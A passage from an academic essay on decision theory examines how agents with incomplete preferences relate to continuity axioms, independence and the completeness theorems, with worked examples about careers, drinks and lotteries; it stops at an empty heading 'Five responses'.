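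### No continuity at all

Without any continuity condition, an agent can have lexicographic priorities, which means it ranks options by the most important consideration and uses the next one only to break ties. An agent that ranks the five options by u and breaks ties by v orders them A, B, E, C, D from best to worst. A lottery with a small chance ε of B and otherwise C scores ε on u and 0 on v, so the agent prefers it to E for every positive ε. At ε = 0 the lottery is C, which the agent ranks below E, and Aumann's condition forbids this reversal.

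These preferences have no gaps, but other preferences with lexicographic priorities can. A doctor might rank treatments first by the patient's chance of survival. Among treatments with the same chance, the doctor prefers one that is better on expected pain or expected cost and no worse on the other, but cannot compare two treatments if one is less painful and the other is cheaper. The doctor's preferences satisfy independence but not Aumann's condition, because even the smallest improvement in survival outweighs any amount of pain and cost.

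The sweetening test gives mixed results for this doctor. Lowering the price of the more painful treatment a little leaves the gap open, and so does lowering it a lot if no saving can make up for extra pain. But raising its survival chance by one in a billion closes the gap. The doctor's gaps occur only between treatments with exactly the same chance of survival, so they might hardly ever arise in practice.

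We can describe the doctor's preferences with two complete lexicographic rankings. One puts survival first and pain second, and the other puts survival first and cost second. The doctor holds one treatment to be at least as good as another when it ranks at least as high in both. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that every preorder that satisfies independence has a representation of this kind, with or without gaps, even if it meets no continuity condition. The representation amounts to a weak unanimity rule in which each member of the panel may have a lexicographic ranking instead of a single utility function, and these rankings may involve infinitely many considerations.

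An agent's preferences may be continuous over only some options. In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) studies preferences that satisfy independence and are partially continuous within a convex set of options, while a separate axiom of "incommensurable preference" applies to options outside it. Herzberg derives a utility representation from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem when preferences are complete, and from Aumann's theorem when they are incomplete. Aumann found the Archimedean principle very compelling, but granted that a lexicographic order may sometimes be the most convenient model and thought a theory covering such cases was desirable.

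## Preferences that compare only options of the same kind

An agent can satisfy independence, mixture continuity and the standard Archimedean condition and still have gaps. It has to give up only what the strong Archimedean condition adds: that a preference for x over y must survive a small enough chance of a third option even when that option and y form a gap. This looks like a cheap way to make room for gaps, but it allows only one pattern of them. McCarthy and Mikkola prove that if a preorder satisfies independence, any two of these properties imply the third:

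- mixture continuity
- the standard Archimedean condition
- comparability is an equivalence relation

Two options are comparable if one is at least as good as the other. Comparability is transitive if an agent that can compare x with y and y with z can also compare x with z. It is then an equivalence relation, because comparability is reflexive and symmetric for any preorder. This divides the options into classes, and the agent ranks all the options within each class but can't compare options from different classes.

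Of the three properties, the weak unanimity rule satisfies only mixture continuity, and the strict unanimity rule satisfies only the standard Archimedean condition. Comparability is not transitive under either rule. Under the weak rule, for example, the agent can compare B with A and A with E, but not B with E.

### An example on the plane

McCarthy and Mikkola give an example in which the options are the points of the plane. The agent compares two points only when their second coordinates are equal, and then prefers the one with the larger first coordinate. Each class is a horizontal line. We can check the conditions one at a time:

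- **Independence** holds. Mixing two points with the same third point, in the same proportion, multiplies the differences between their coordinates by a positive number. It never changes whether the second coordinates are equal or which first coordinate is larger.
- **Mixture continuity** holds. If every mixture of x and y with some chance of x is at least as good as z, then all these mixtures lie on the same horizontal line as z, and so does y. The first coordinate of y cannot be smaller than that of z, because it is the limit of numbers that are not.
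- **The standard Archimedean condition** holds and **the strong one** fails, just as for the agent that compares lotteries over A to E only when their v-scores are equal. Mixing (1, 0) with any chance of (0, 1) moves it off the line it shares with (0, 0).

Every strict preference of this agent is fragile, because moving one of the two points slightly up or down creates a gap. The agent's gaps, however, are robust, because if two points lie on different horizontal lines, any two points close enough to them also lie on different horizontal lines.

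### Why comparability becomes transitive

The direct proof of the completeness theorem for lotteries already contains the main step. If mixture continuity and the standard Archimedean condition hold, every improving direction is a positive multiple of a single direction c plus a neutral direction. Two options are therefore comparable exactly when the difference between them is a multiple of c (positive, negative or zero) plus a neutral direction. The sum of two such differences has the same form. So if x is comparable with y and y with z, x is comparable with z. (An agent with no strict preferences has no direction c, but then comparability is just indifference, which is transitive.)

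For the other two implications, suppose comparability is transitive. The agent's preferences are complete within each class, and independence keeps every mixture of two comparable options in their class. The short proofs that link the continuity conditions for complete preferences then apply to each class separately. To derive mixture continuity, we must also show that y is in the same class as z. Both x and the half-and-half mixture of x and y are comparable with z, so they are comparable with each other. Independence lets us remove the half of x that they share, so x is comparable with y and, by transitivity, y is comparable with z.

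Galaabaatar and colleagues write that all of McCarthy and Mikkola's results follow from their own, which do not assume independence. This is true of the completeness theorem but not of the result about comparability. Suppose the options are chances of winning a prize. An agent prefers a certain win to both a 50% chance and no chance, and makes no other comparisons between different chances. Mixture continuity holds because each set of probabilities that it requires to be closed is either finite or contains every probability. The standard Archimedean condition holds because the agent never prefers one option to a second and the second to a third. But the agent can compare both a 50% chance and no chance with a certain win, and cannot compare them with each other.

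### Two kinds of prize

For an example with lotteries, suppose the prizes are two drinks, cocoa and water, and two careers, accountant and clown. Cocoa scores 1, water 0, accountant 1,000 and clown 0. The agent compares two lotteries only when they give the same total chance of a career, and then prefers the one with the higher expected score.

This agent prefers cocoa to water, but it cannot compare water with cocoa that carries a one-in-a-million chance of becoming an accountant instead. It also cannot compare cocoa with a career as an accountant or a clown, and improving either option would not change this. Even if the clown job paid ten million dollars a year, the agent still could not compare it with cocoa.

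But the agent has an exact exchange rate between improvements in drinks and improvements in careers. A coin toss between cocoa and being a clown gives the same chance of a career as a coin toss between water and being an accountant, so the agent has to rank them. Whatever the scores, independence lets the agent compare each of these coin tosses with a coin toss between water and being a clown, so if comparability is transitive, the agent can compare them with each other. With the scores above, having cocoa instead of water matters exactly a thousandth as much as being an accountant instead of a clown. It is hard to imagine someone being this precise about the two improvements yet having no view on whether any drink is better than any career.

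The weak unanimity rule can represent these preferences with infinitely many utility functions, one for every number k, positive or negative. Each function adds k to the scores above for both careers. If two lotteries give different chances of a career, the one with the higher chance scores higher when k is positive and large enough, but lower when k is negative and large enough. The functions therefore all rank two lotteries the same way only when the chances are equal.

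The range of k has to be unlimited. If k could only range from −500 to 500, every function would rank being an accountant above both cocoa and being a clown, while cocoa and being a clown would still be incomparable. Comparability would no longer be transitive, and the standard Archimedean condition would fail.

### A ranked part and a part that must match

When the options fill a whole vector space, as on the plane, McCarthy and Mikkola decompose each option into a part in a subspace V₁ and a part in a subspace V₂. Two options are comparable exactly when their parts in V₂ are equal. V₁ consists of the neutral directions, the multiples of c and their sums, so a single utility function can rank the options within each class. On the plane, V₁ is the horizontal direction and V₂ can be the vertical one. Lotteries fill only part of a vector space, but the same idea applies. In the example of drinks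 and careers, the part that must match is the chance of a career.

The part that must match need not correspond to a kind of prize. For example, the agent that compares lotteries over A to E only when their v-scores are equal cannot compare D = (0, −1) with any of the other four options. But it ranks a coin toss between A and D below B and above C, because the toss scores (0.5, 0).

V₂ can also be chosen in more than one way. On the plane, any direction that is not horizontal would work as well as the vertical one. Each direction pairs each point on one horizontal line with a point on every other horizontal line, but nothing in the agent's preferences makes one pairing better than another. The number k represents the same freedom of choice in the lottery example.

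In 1962, Aumann claimed without proof that a decomposition of this kind exists for finite-dimensional spaces. He assumed mixture continuity and the strong Archimedean condition, so by the completeness theorem any nontrivial preferences have only one class, and there is nothing in V₂ to match. McCarthy and Mikkola assume only the standard Archimedean condition, so an agent with strict preferences can have more than one class. They also allow infinitely many dimensions.

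### No option above both

Under this pattern, two incomparable options x and y can have no common superior, meaning an option at least as good as both. If z were such an option, then x would be comparable with z and z with y, so x and y would be comparable. For the same reason, x and y can have no common inferior.

Comparability is transitive exactly when no two incomparable options have a common superior or a common inferior. Suppose x is comparable with y and y with z, but x is not comparable with z. Then y cannot rank between x and z, because transitivity of preference would make them comparable. So y must be a common superior or a common inferior of x and z.

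Under independence, the problem remains even if incomparable options may have a common superior but not a common inferior. Suppose x and y are incomparable and z is at least as good as both. Then a coin toss between x and z is incomparable to a coin toss between y and z, and a coin toss between x and y is a common inferior of those two coin tosses.

McCarthy and Mikkola call the ban demanding because someone who finds two options hard to compare can usually imagine something better than both and something worse than both. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. Neither seems better, even if the lawyer earns an extra $1,000, so by the sweetening test they form a gap. But Chang also thinks that for at least some pairs of very different options, adding enough money to one makes it better than the other, and taking enough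 away makes it worse. If the careers are such a pair, a lawyer's career with a very high salary is better than both of the original careers, and one with a very low salary is worse than both. An agent that satisfies the three axioms must therefore either rank the original careers or hold that no salary, however high or low, would settle the choice.

The same difficulty arises for John Broome's picture of hard choices, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007). Suppose a range of legal careers runs from clearly worse than a particular musical career to clearly better. In the middle is a zone of legal careers that are neither better nor worse than the musical one. (Broome attributes this zone to vagueness.) If comparability is transitive and the agent ranks the legal careers among themselves, it can compare the musical career with either all of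 them or none, so any zone of incomparability must cover the whole range.

Chang grants that some options may be too different for any series of small improvements to make one better than the other, but finds such cases hard to find. We can usually compare a superb example of one kind with a pitiful example of another. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is less creative than either. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, by a fourth relation called being "on a par". This doesn't remove the conflict with the axioms. If two artists are on a par, neither is at least as creative as the other, so the ranking is still incomplete in the sense that matters for the theorem.

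The most promising candidates for separate kinds are goods that people refuse to trade. Joseph Raz's example, also in the encyclopedia entry, is an offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Raz holds that treating companionship and money as incommensurable is part of having such a relationship, not that companionship is worth more. But a month with one's spouse and an unexpected gift of the same sum is presumably better than either the month together without the money or the month apart with it. The two options therefore have a common superior, which is likely whenever two goods can be enjoyed together.

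The pattern is more natural where the question of which option is better doesn't arise. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of asking whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Designers could also give an artificial agent such preferences, for example by training it to compare only "lives" of the same length.

### The largest sets of comparable options

Gorno's *The structure of incomplete preferences* (2017) studies agents with gaps in their preferences by grouping their options into maximal sets of comparable options. Gorno uses these sets to describe the agent's choices in terms of local utility functions. The maximal sets often overlap. Under the weak unanimity rule, for example, they all contain A and D.

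Comparability is transitive exactly when no two maximal sets overlap. If two different maximal sets share an option y, some x in one and some z in the other must form a gap, since otherwise the agent could compare everything in the two sets combined. Both x and z are comparable with y, so comparability is not transitive.

Separate classes can also arise without independence or lotteries. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* considers agents that meet both of Schmeidler's continuity conditions on a compact space and whose sets of mutually indifferent options are connected. If such an agent's preferences have no jumps (strict preferences with no option ranked in between), each maximal set is either a whole connected piece of the space or a set of mutually indifferent options, so no two maximal sets overlap. For example, if an agent ranks numbers by size within each of two separate intervals but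 never across them, its maximal sets are the two intervals.

If jumps between options are allowed, two options with a gap between them can have a common superior. Suppose there are only three options, with no lotteries over them: an ordinary legal career, an ordinary philosophical career, and a legal career that pays ten million dollars a year. An agent may prefer the highly paid career to both of the others and have a gap between those two. Each option is a separate piece of the space, so both continuity conditions hold automatically. But if the lawyer's salary can take every value in between, the legal careers form one connected piece, and the continuity conditions rule out this combination of preferences.

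In the case without jumps, any class that contains a strict preference is a separate piece of the space, so small changes never move an option out of it. The horizontal lines on the plane, by contrast, lie arbitrarily close together, so a tiny change can move an option from one class to another. The agent on the plane violates Schmeidler's open condition, because the points better than (0, 0) form a half-line, and points just above or below that half-line are not better than (0, 0).

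Furtado, Nascimento and Riella (2023), in *Rational choice with full-comparability domains*, model an agent that divides its options into sets within which its preferences are complete and maximises within each set. If comparability is transitive and the agent uses the comparability classes as these sets, it can choose any option that is the best available of its kind. These are exactly the options that nothing else in the menu beats. A poor option can therefore be acceptable because it is the only one of its kind. If the agent with two kinds of prize is offered water, a career as a clown and a career as an accountant, it can choose the water but not the career as a clown. Raising the accountant's salary would not rule out the water, but adding cocoa to the menu would.

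## Treating strict and weak preference as separate relations

The completeness theorems share the premise that x is strictly better than y exactly when x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. This premise is easy to overlook because it appears among the definitions rather than the axioms. Galaabaatar and colleagues, for example, define strict preference this way before they state any condition on it.

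The closed condition restricts weak preference and the open condition restricts strict preference. Together they can rule out gaps only because one relation determines the other. The first step of Schmeidler's proof uses this premise to infer that if z is at least as good as y but not better, then z and y are equally good. Without the premise, this inference fails and the proof can't continue.

### Starting from strict preference

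Some decision theorists start from strict preference and define weak preference in terms of it. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) favor this approach because they think strict preference, unlike weak preference, "has a clear choice meaning".

The simplest way to define weak preference from strict preference is to count x as at least as good as y whenever y is not better than x. Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, objects that this definition already implies completeness. Two options cannot each be better than the other, so at least one always counts as at least as good as the other. Rechenauer takes this as a reason to regard weak preference as the more fundamental relation. Karni and Vierø attribute Schmeidler's result to the same definition, but that cannot be quite right, since the definition would leave no incomparable options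 for the theorem to rule out. Schmeidler's theorem relies on defining strict preference from weak preference.

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, use a definition that leaves room for gaps:

x ≽ y if and only if every option better than x is also better than y.

Two options are then equally good when exactly the same options are better than each of them. If preferences are complete, this agrees with the usual definition.

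The definition needs care when nothing is better than a given option. Take the strict unanimity rule for lotteries over A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 0), D = (0, −1) and E = (0, 1). No lottery scores above 1 on either utility, so nothing is better than A, B or E. The condition holds trivially for all three, so the definition ranks them as equally good, even though A is better than C and B is not. Karni and Vierø avoid the problem because their prizes are sums of money with no upper limit. Adding a sixth prize, F = (2, 2), is enough to avoid it here.

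With F available, B is at least as good as C, because anything better than B scores above 1 on u and above 0 on v, and so is also better than C. C is not at least as good as B, because A is better than C but not better than B. Yet B is not strictly better than C, because they tie on v.

There is still a gap between B and E, because adding a 0.1 chance of F improves either one without making it better than the other. The lottery 0.9B + 0.1F scores (1.1, 0.2), and the lottery 0.9E + 0.1F scores (0.2, 1.1).

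### Both kinds of continuity, with gaps

The same reasoning applies to every pair of lotteries over the six prizes. One is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both utilities. The agent therefore has the weak preference of the weak unanimity rule and the strict preference of the strict unanimity rule, and so meets both the closed and open conditions. Mixture continuity also holds, although the strict rule violates it under the usual definition. Both relations are transitive and the space is connected, but B and E still form a gap.

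Karni (2011) argues in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences* that, under Galaabaatar and Karni's definition of weak preference, an agent can have incomplete preferences and keep all the continuity properties of complete ones.

The definition does not always guarantee this. If strict preference meets the open condition, the options at least as good as y form a closed set. They are the options that remain after removing, for every option h that is not better than y, all the options worse than h. Each removal takes away an open set, so what remains is closed.

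The options at most as good as x need not form a closed set. An example is the earlier agent that prefers every number above 2 to every number below 1 and has no other strict preferences. The options better than 0.5 are the numbers above 2, and these are all better than y exactly when y is below 1. The options at most as good as 0.5 are therefore the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, which do not form a closed set.

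For lotteries over finitely many prizes, independence closes this hole. Suppose x is at least as good as each of y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, which approach y, and let h be better than x. By independence, a coin toss between h and x is better than x, so it is better than every yₙ. We can split the move from y to h into two parts:

h − y = (toss − yₙ) + (h − toss + yₙ − y).

The first part is an improvement. The move from the toss to h is also an improvement. When yₙ is close enough to y, the second part is so close to that move that, by the open condition, it is an improvement too. So h is better than y, and x is at least as good as y.

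### What choices would show

Separating the two relations creates a new kind of pair. B is at least as good as C but not better than C, and C is not at least as good as B, so the options are not equally good and the pair is not a gap. Of the ten pairs among the original five options, the six that tie on one utility are like this. Karni and Vierø call two options "noncomparable" when they are neither strictly ranked nor equally good, which puts B and C in the same category as B and E. Under this definition, one of two noncomparable options can be at least as good as the other.

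Suppose, as before, that the agent accepts any option that nothing else on the menu beats. Offered only B and C, it accepts either. It would do the same with two equally good options, or with B and E, so its choices distinguish these cases only on larger menus.

| Relation between x and y | Example | Is there a menu where x is acceptable and y is not? | Is there a menu where y is acceptable and x is not? |
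|---|---|---|---|
| x is better | A and C | Yes, the pair itself | No |
| x is at least as good, y is not, and x is not better | B and C | Yes: A, B and C | No |
| Equally good | C and a coin toss between D and E | No | No |
| Gap | B and E | Yes: B, E and 0.9E + 0.1F | Yes: B, E and 0.9B + 0.1F |

So Galaabaatar and Karni's definition does have a behavioural meaning for an agent that chooses like this. B is at least as good as C because B is acceptable whenever both are on the menu and C is acceptable. Giarlotta and Watson discuss this relation as a kind of revealed preference. They pair it with a looser one, which holds between x and y if x is acceptable on at least one menu that contains y.

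An experimenter would have to record every option that a subject finds acceptable. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, came close to this by showing 138 subjects 50 menus of consumer goods and letting them choose several items from each. Most subjects came close to maximising a utility function, with at least one real indifference and typically more than three. Karni and Vierø describe a different experiment, in which Cettolin and Riedl offered subjects a bet, a lottery with the same payoffs, or a 50-50 mixture of the two. About half the subjects chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it, which the experimenters read as a sign of incomplete preferences. That pattern may separate indifference from noncomparability, but it doesn't distinguish B and C from B and E.

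No finite set of menus could settle the matter completely. If C carries a one-in-a-million chance of E, it scores (0, 0.000001) and forms a true gap with B. To see this in the agent's choices, an experimenter would need an option better than B but not better than C. Mixing F into B produces such an option only if the chance of F is at most one in two million.

A more basic reason to doubt how much the new definition achieves is that it leaves every strict preference unchanged. An agent that follows the strict unanimity rule therefore makes the same choices as before and is just as sensitive to tiny changes in the odds. If the agent instead chose B over C whenever B is at least as good as C and not the reverse, it would be following the weak unanimity rule, which is also sensitive to such changes.

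### When the looser relation must be complete

Giarlotta and Watson extend Schmeidler's theorem to agents with two preference relations. One is strict in its standards and records only the comparisons the agent is sure of. The other is looser and adds comparisons that the agent merely tolerates. Write x R y when x is at least as good as y by the strict standards, and x S y when it is at least as good by the loose ones. "Strictly better by S" means that x S y holds and y S x does not. The two relations must fit together as follows:

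- R is a preorder, and S contains every comparison in R.
- Combining a comparison in R with one in S gives a comparison in S. If x R y and y S z, or x S y and y R z, then x S z.
- If x is strictly better than y by S, it is also strictly better by R.

Schmeidler's continuity conditions can be divided between the relations, so that R meets the closed condition and S meets the open condition. Giarlotta and Watson prove that if the space is also connected, and every option is strictly better or strictly worse under S than some other option, then S is complete, though R may not be.

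The agent from the previous example has relations of this kind. R is "scores at least as high on both utilities", and S is "not strictly worse than", which here means "scores at least as high on at least one utility". S is complete. Under S, B and E are equally good because neither is strictly worse than the other.

Every S that satisfies the conditions makes B and E comparable. If S made B strictly better than C, then by the open condition, B with a small enough chance of D would also be strictly better than C by S, and therefore by R. But that lottery scores below C on v, so B is not strictly better than C by S. Since B R C holds, B S C holds too, and so C S B must hold. E is at least as good as C by R, and combining E R C with C S B gives E S B. The same argument with the utilities exchanged gives B S E, so B and E are tied under S.

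The general proof keeps the second step of Schmeidler's argument. Suppose v and w are incomparable by S.

1. By that step, no option is strictly worse than both by S, and none is strictly better than both. The only change is that S makes the relevant set open and R makes it closed, because the options strictly worse than both by S are exactly those at most as good as both by R.
2. If z is strictly better or strictly worse than v by S, then z and w are also incomparable. Take the case where z is worse than v. If z S w held, combining it with v R z would give v S w. If w were strictly better than z, then z would be worse than both v and w.
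3. Repeating this step shows that w is incomparable with everything linked to v by a chain of strict rankings in S. So w itself is not linked to v.
4. Every option is strictly ranked against another one, so each set of linked options is a union of open sets. If there were more than one such set, they would split the space into separate open parts.

The requirement that every option be strictly ranked against something is necessary for completeness. Giarlotta and Watson start from a diagonal strip of the plane that runs without end from upper left to lower right, so a very high score on one utility comes with a very low score on the other. They use the same R and S as above and add one extra option, which the options in the strip approach as they go to infinity in either direction. Neither R nor S ranks the extra option against any other. The space is connected and the continuity conditions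 hold, but S is incomplete because of the extra option.

Completeness of S is a weaker result than it may sound, because S need not be transitive. For example, C is not strictly worse than E, and E is not strictly worse than A, but C is strictly worse than A. So, unlike the theorem for a single relation, this theorem does not force the agent to have an exchange rate between u and v. B and E count as equally good by S even after either one is slightly sweetened, just as they would if there were a gap between them.

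To make S transitive as well, Giarlotta and Watson replace the requirement about strict rankings with a new one. If x is strictly better than y by R, then x must also be strictly better than y by S whenever there is some z such that either x S z and z is strictly better than y by S, or x is strictly better than z by S and z S y. They then need only one strict ranking in S to prove that S is complete and transitive. Schmeidler's theorem is the special case in which R and S are the same. The five-option example violates the new requirement because B is strictly better than C by R, B S A, and A is strictly better than C by S, but B is not strictly better than C by S.

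These results don't cover every model with two relations. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, pair the rankings an agent finds easy, such as $10 over $5, with the preferences it reveals when it has to choose between two options. They require every strict preference among the easy rankings to carry over to the revealed ones, so an agent that is sure B is better than C must also reveal a strict preference for B over C. Giarlotta and Watson require strict preferences to carry over in the opposite direction. Nishimura and Ok assume the revealed relation is complete rather than proving it, because an agent that has to pick one of two options always reveals a preference between them.

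## Whether the theorems are a reason to have complete preferences

We can turn the completeness theorem for lotteries into an argument about rationality:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. They satisfy mixture continuity.
3. They satisfy the strong Archimedean condition.
4. A rational agent strictly prefers at least one option to another.
5. Lotteries form a connected space, because a probability can be any real number from 0 to 1.
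6. So rational preferences are complete.

The conclusion follows if we define strict preference from weak preference in the usual way. Independence is not a premise because Galaabaatar and colleagues do not need it, as long as premise 3 covers changes to the worse option as well as the better one. Anyone who thinks a rational agent can have incomplete preferences must therefore reject one of the five premises or the usual definition.

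### Transitivity, strict preference and connectedness

Few defenders of gaps want to give up transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is open to a money pump, in which a trader charges it a little for each swap until it holds what it started with and has less money. *Preferences over all random variables* (Assa and Zimper, 2017) mentions this as the standard reason for requiring transitivity. Premise 4 is even harder to deny, since an agent without any strict preference has no reason to choose one thing over another.

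Premise 5 is more open to doubt. Nobody can tell a 50% chance from a 50.0000001% chance, and the theorem can fail if probabilities must be ratios of whole numbers. But it would be odd if a gap in someone's preferences between two careers were reasonable only because no lottery could have an irrational probability such as 1/√2.

Connectedness also depends on which options count as close to each other. Giarlotta and Watson showed that a suitable notion of closeness makes any preferences continuous, but breaks the space into pieces. Assa and Zimper explain why this is a poor solution. Take a series of bets that pay a dollar if a coin lands heads and slightly less if it lands tails, with the shortfall shrinking towards zero. Most people would treat these bets as more and more like a sure dollar. But if every set of options is open, the bets never count as getting closer to it. Preferences that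 are continuous only in this sense can still change abruptly when an option changes a little, so the argument really depends on premises 2 and 3.

### Infinitesimal differences in value

McCarthy and Mikkola describe mixture continuity and the strong Archimedean condition as two ways of ruling out infinitesimal differences in value. Suppose x is better than y, but adding any chance of z, however small, removes that preference. Then the advantage of x over y seems smaller than any fraction of what is at stake with z. Or suppose every mixture of x and y with some chance of x is at least as good as z, but y is not. Then y seems to fall short of z by less than any fraction of the advantage of x over y.

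McCarthy and Mikkola agree with Aumann, and with Manzini and Mariotti, that the two conditions are about equally plausible in the abstract. Aumann used a weaker condition than either in his own theory because, according to McCarthy and colleagues, he thought mixture continuity was too strong for the purpose.

Talk of infinitesimals suits complete preferences better than preferences with gaps. Under the weak unanimity rule, B = (1, 0) is preferred to C = (0, 0), but adding any chance of D = (0, −1) to B removes that preference. This happens only because B and C tie exactly on v, which is different from B having an infinitesimal lead. Because of the same tie, B is not at least as good as C under the strict rule. So an agent can reject infinitesimal differences in value and still have gaps.

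### A small chance of something incomparable

The strong Archimedean condition is open to doubt. Suppose someone prefers an accounting job with free coffee to the same job without it, but has no preference between the job without coffee and a career as a clown, and isn't indifferent between them either. The condition requires that some chance of becoming a clown be too small to upset the preference for coffee, but there is no obvious reason why such a chance must exist.

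One answer is that every real option carries tiny chances of almost everything, so if such chances could undo any preference, an agent would have few preferences about real options.

But calling a chance "small enough" assumes that the coffee and the careers can be measured on a common scale. If independence holds and the coffee outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a clown, then becoming a clown and also gaining 999,999 times the benefit of the coffee is an improvement. So the condition requires every strict preference, however trivial, to limit how bad it can be to switch between any two options the person can't compare. Someone who can't compare the two careers may well deny that a preference for coffee sets any such limit.

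This denial usually also violates the standard Archimedean condition, which Arrow defended with the example of a cent and a tiny chance of death. Suppose no chance of the clown career is small enough, and consider a clown job so badly paid that it is worse than both the ordinary clown career and the accounting job without coffee. By independence, replacing the ordinary clown career with the badly paid one makes the lottery worse, so no chance of the badly paid job is small enough either. But the agent prefers accounting with coffee to accounting without it, and accounting without it to the badly paid clown job, so the Archimedean condition requires some chance of the badly paid job to be small enough. The agent could avoid this violation only if no option were worse than both careers, which is rarely true of real gaps in preferences.

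The result is milder than in Arrow's example. When the coffee comes with a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad job, the agent has no preference between taking it and refusing it, and may do either. Still, people cross busy streets for coffee and seem sure that it is worth the risk.

The alternative is to reject mixture continuity, which the strict unanimity rule violates. If u and v are the judgements of two partners, this also looks strange at first, because B doesn't count as at least as good as C even though one partner prefers B and the other is indifferent. It makes more sense if u and v are rough estimates and the agent wants to make only comparisons that would survive a small correction, since an exact tie on v would not survive one. So which continuity condition is less plausible depends on what the agent's preferences are supposed to express.

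### Money pumps for continuity

A money pump against agents that violate continuity would give the argument independent support. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers something close to one. The axiom at issue requires that, for any three strictly ranked options, some mixture of the best and the worst be better than the middle one (the standard Archimedean condition) and some mixture of them be worse (its mirror image).

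Gustafsson's opening example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for the second bar. This person would give up the same amount of candy to remove a chance of death from the two bars, however small the chance. A trader could collect that candy while almost certainly providing nothing in return. A second money pump works against the opposite kind of agent, one that prefers any chance of the best option, however small, to the middle one.

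Neither agent is certain to lose, so Gustafsson needs a stronger principle than the one behind ordinary money pumps, namely that a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything. Gustafsson grants that this may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses. Some agents violate continuity and still can't be pumped into a sure loss, such as one that always minimises the chance of the worst outcome and looks at the next worst only to break ties. Someone who regards death as infinitely worse than losing a candy bar can also reply that the payment is worth it. Gustafsson calls such behaviour fanatical, but concedes that the argument is compelling only if we rule out infinite differences in preference.

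The argument from continuity to completeness has a more serious problem. An agent can also violate continuity because there is a preferential gap between mixtures of the best and worst options and the middle one, as happens under the weak unanimity rule. Gustafsson excludes this case by assuming completeness, which he defends with a separate money-pump argument. If that defence succeeds, the argument from continuity is unnecessary, and if it fails, the case for continuity lacks support for one of its premises.

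The candy-bar pump also fails against the weak rule. Suppose an agent holds B with a small chance ε of getting D instead. This gamble scores (1 − ε, −ε). A trader offers to remove the chance of D for a fee. If the fee lowers both scores by 0.01, the agent refuses whenever ε is below 0.01. If the fee lowers only u, the two options form a gap, so the agent may pay but doesn't have to.

### The argument in reverse

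If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one of its premises is false too. So if the sweetening test shows that some gaps in preferences are reasonable, rationality does not require both continuity conditions.

The theorem limits which combinations of confidence are consistent, but it doesn't determine which one to start with. Suppose two people are certain of the other premises. The first is 90% confident that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, so she can be at most 10% confident that rationality requires both continuity conditions. If she finds the two conditions equally plausible, she can be at most 55% confident in each. The second starts out 90% confident in each condition, so he must be at least 80% confident that rationality requires completeness.

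The evidence seems to favour gaps in preferences. Examples such as Arrow's involve three options that the agent can already rank, so they don't directly support a continuity condition about incomparable options. Cases where preferences are complete don't favour one continuity condition over another either, because the conditions are equivalent when preferences are complete and satisfy independence. Particular cases support gaps, such as a choice between careers that a small raise in one doesn't settle. A defender of completeness can reply that people in these cases haven't finished thinking, or that their words are vague. That is surely true of some cases, but the defence works only if it is true of all of them.

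Continuity can even be a reason against completeness. Assa and Zimper consider every way of assigning sums of money to the states of an uncertain world, with no limit on the sums. Mixing two of these options averages their payoffs in each state, as a diversified portfolio does. Assa and Zimper prove that complete and nontrivial preferences over all these options cannot satisfy both the closed condition and convexity, which requires that if two options are each at least as good as x, so is any average of them. Incomplete preferences can satisfy both, for instance if one option counts as at least as good as another only when it pays at least as much in almost every state.

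### Technical assumptions and finite evidence

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, calls continuity and other topological assumptions "merely 'technical'" when taken by themselves, because no observation can verify or falsify them. Schmeidler had already written in 1971 that such assumptions have no intuitive meaning in the study of behaviour, but he warned that they may imply "a very restrictive condition". Khan and Uyanık contrast the two passages, but acknowledge that Wakker qualifies his claim. He thinks we should judge conditions in combination, because continuity may have empirical meaning when combined with other conditions.

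Wakker illustrates this with a person who ranks options with three numerical features. Keep the third feature fixed. The person is indifferent between (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1). These choices don't contradict continuity, completeness or transitivity taken singly, nor the requirement that a feature two options share not affect their ranking. Together, however, these conditions imply that the person ranks options by adding up a score for each feature. If f and g are the scores for the first two features, the two indifferences give

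f(−1) + g(0) = f(0) + g(−1) and f(1) + g(−1) = f(−1) + g(1).

Adding the equations and cancelling gives f(1) + g(0) = f(0) + g(1), so the person should be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). An observer who is sure of the other conditions can conclude that continuity fails.

No finite set of choices can refute either continuity condition for lotteries on its own. An observer would have to check infinitely many mixtures of x and y to show that an agent violates mixture continuity. Showing a violation of the strong Archimedean condition would require showing that no chance of z is small enough, but smaller chances would remain untested after any number of trials.

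Yet if preferences are transitive, the three answers in the ice cream example show that they are incomplete, so by the theorem at least one of the two conditions fails.

The answers don't reveal which one. Suppose we replace u and v with u + 0.001v and v + 0.001u and apply the strict unanimity rule. The scores of the five options become

A = (1.001, 1.001), B = (1, 0.001), C = (0, 0), D = (−0.001, −1), E = (0.001, 1).

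This agent has the same nine preferences and one gap that the weak rule gives with the original utilities. The two agents differ only over certain lotteries. For example, the new agent still prefers B to C when B carries a chance of D below 1 in 1,001, but has a gap between them when the chance is exactly 1 in 1,001, which violates mixture continuity. We can make the difference as hard to detect as we like by replacing 0.001 with a smaller number.

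Defenders of completeness can't cite anyone's choices as evidence for both continuity conditions, so they have to rely on intuitions about infinite series of lotteries that nobody will face. Experiments can't refute either condition separately, but someone who allows gaps in preferences can drop one without committing the agent to any particular absurd choice.

### Five responses

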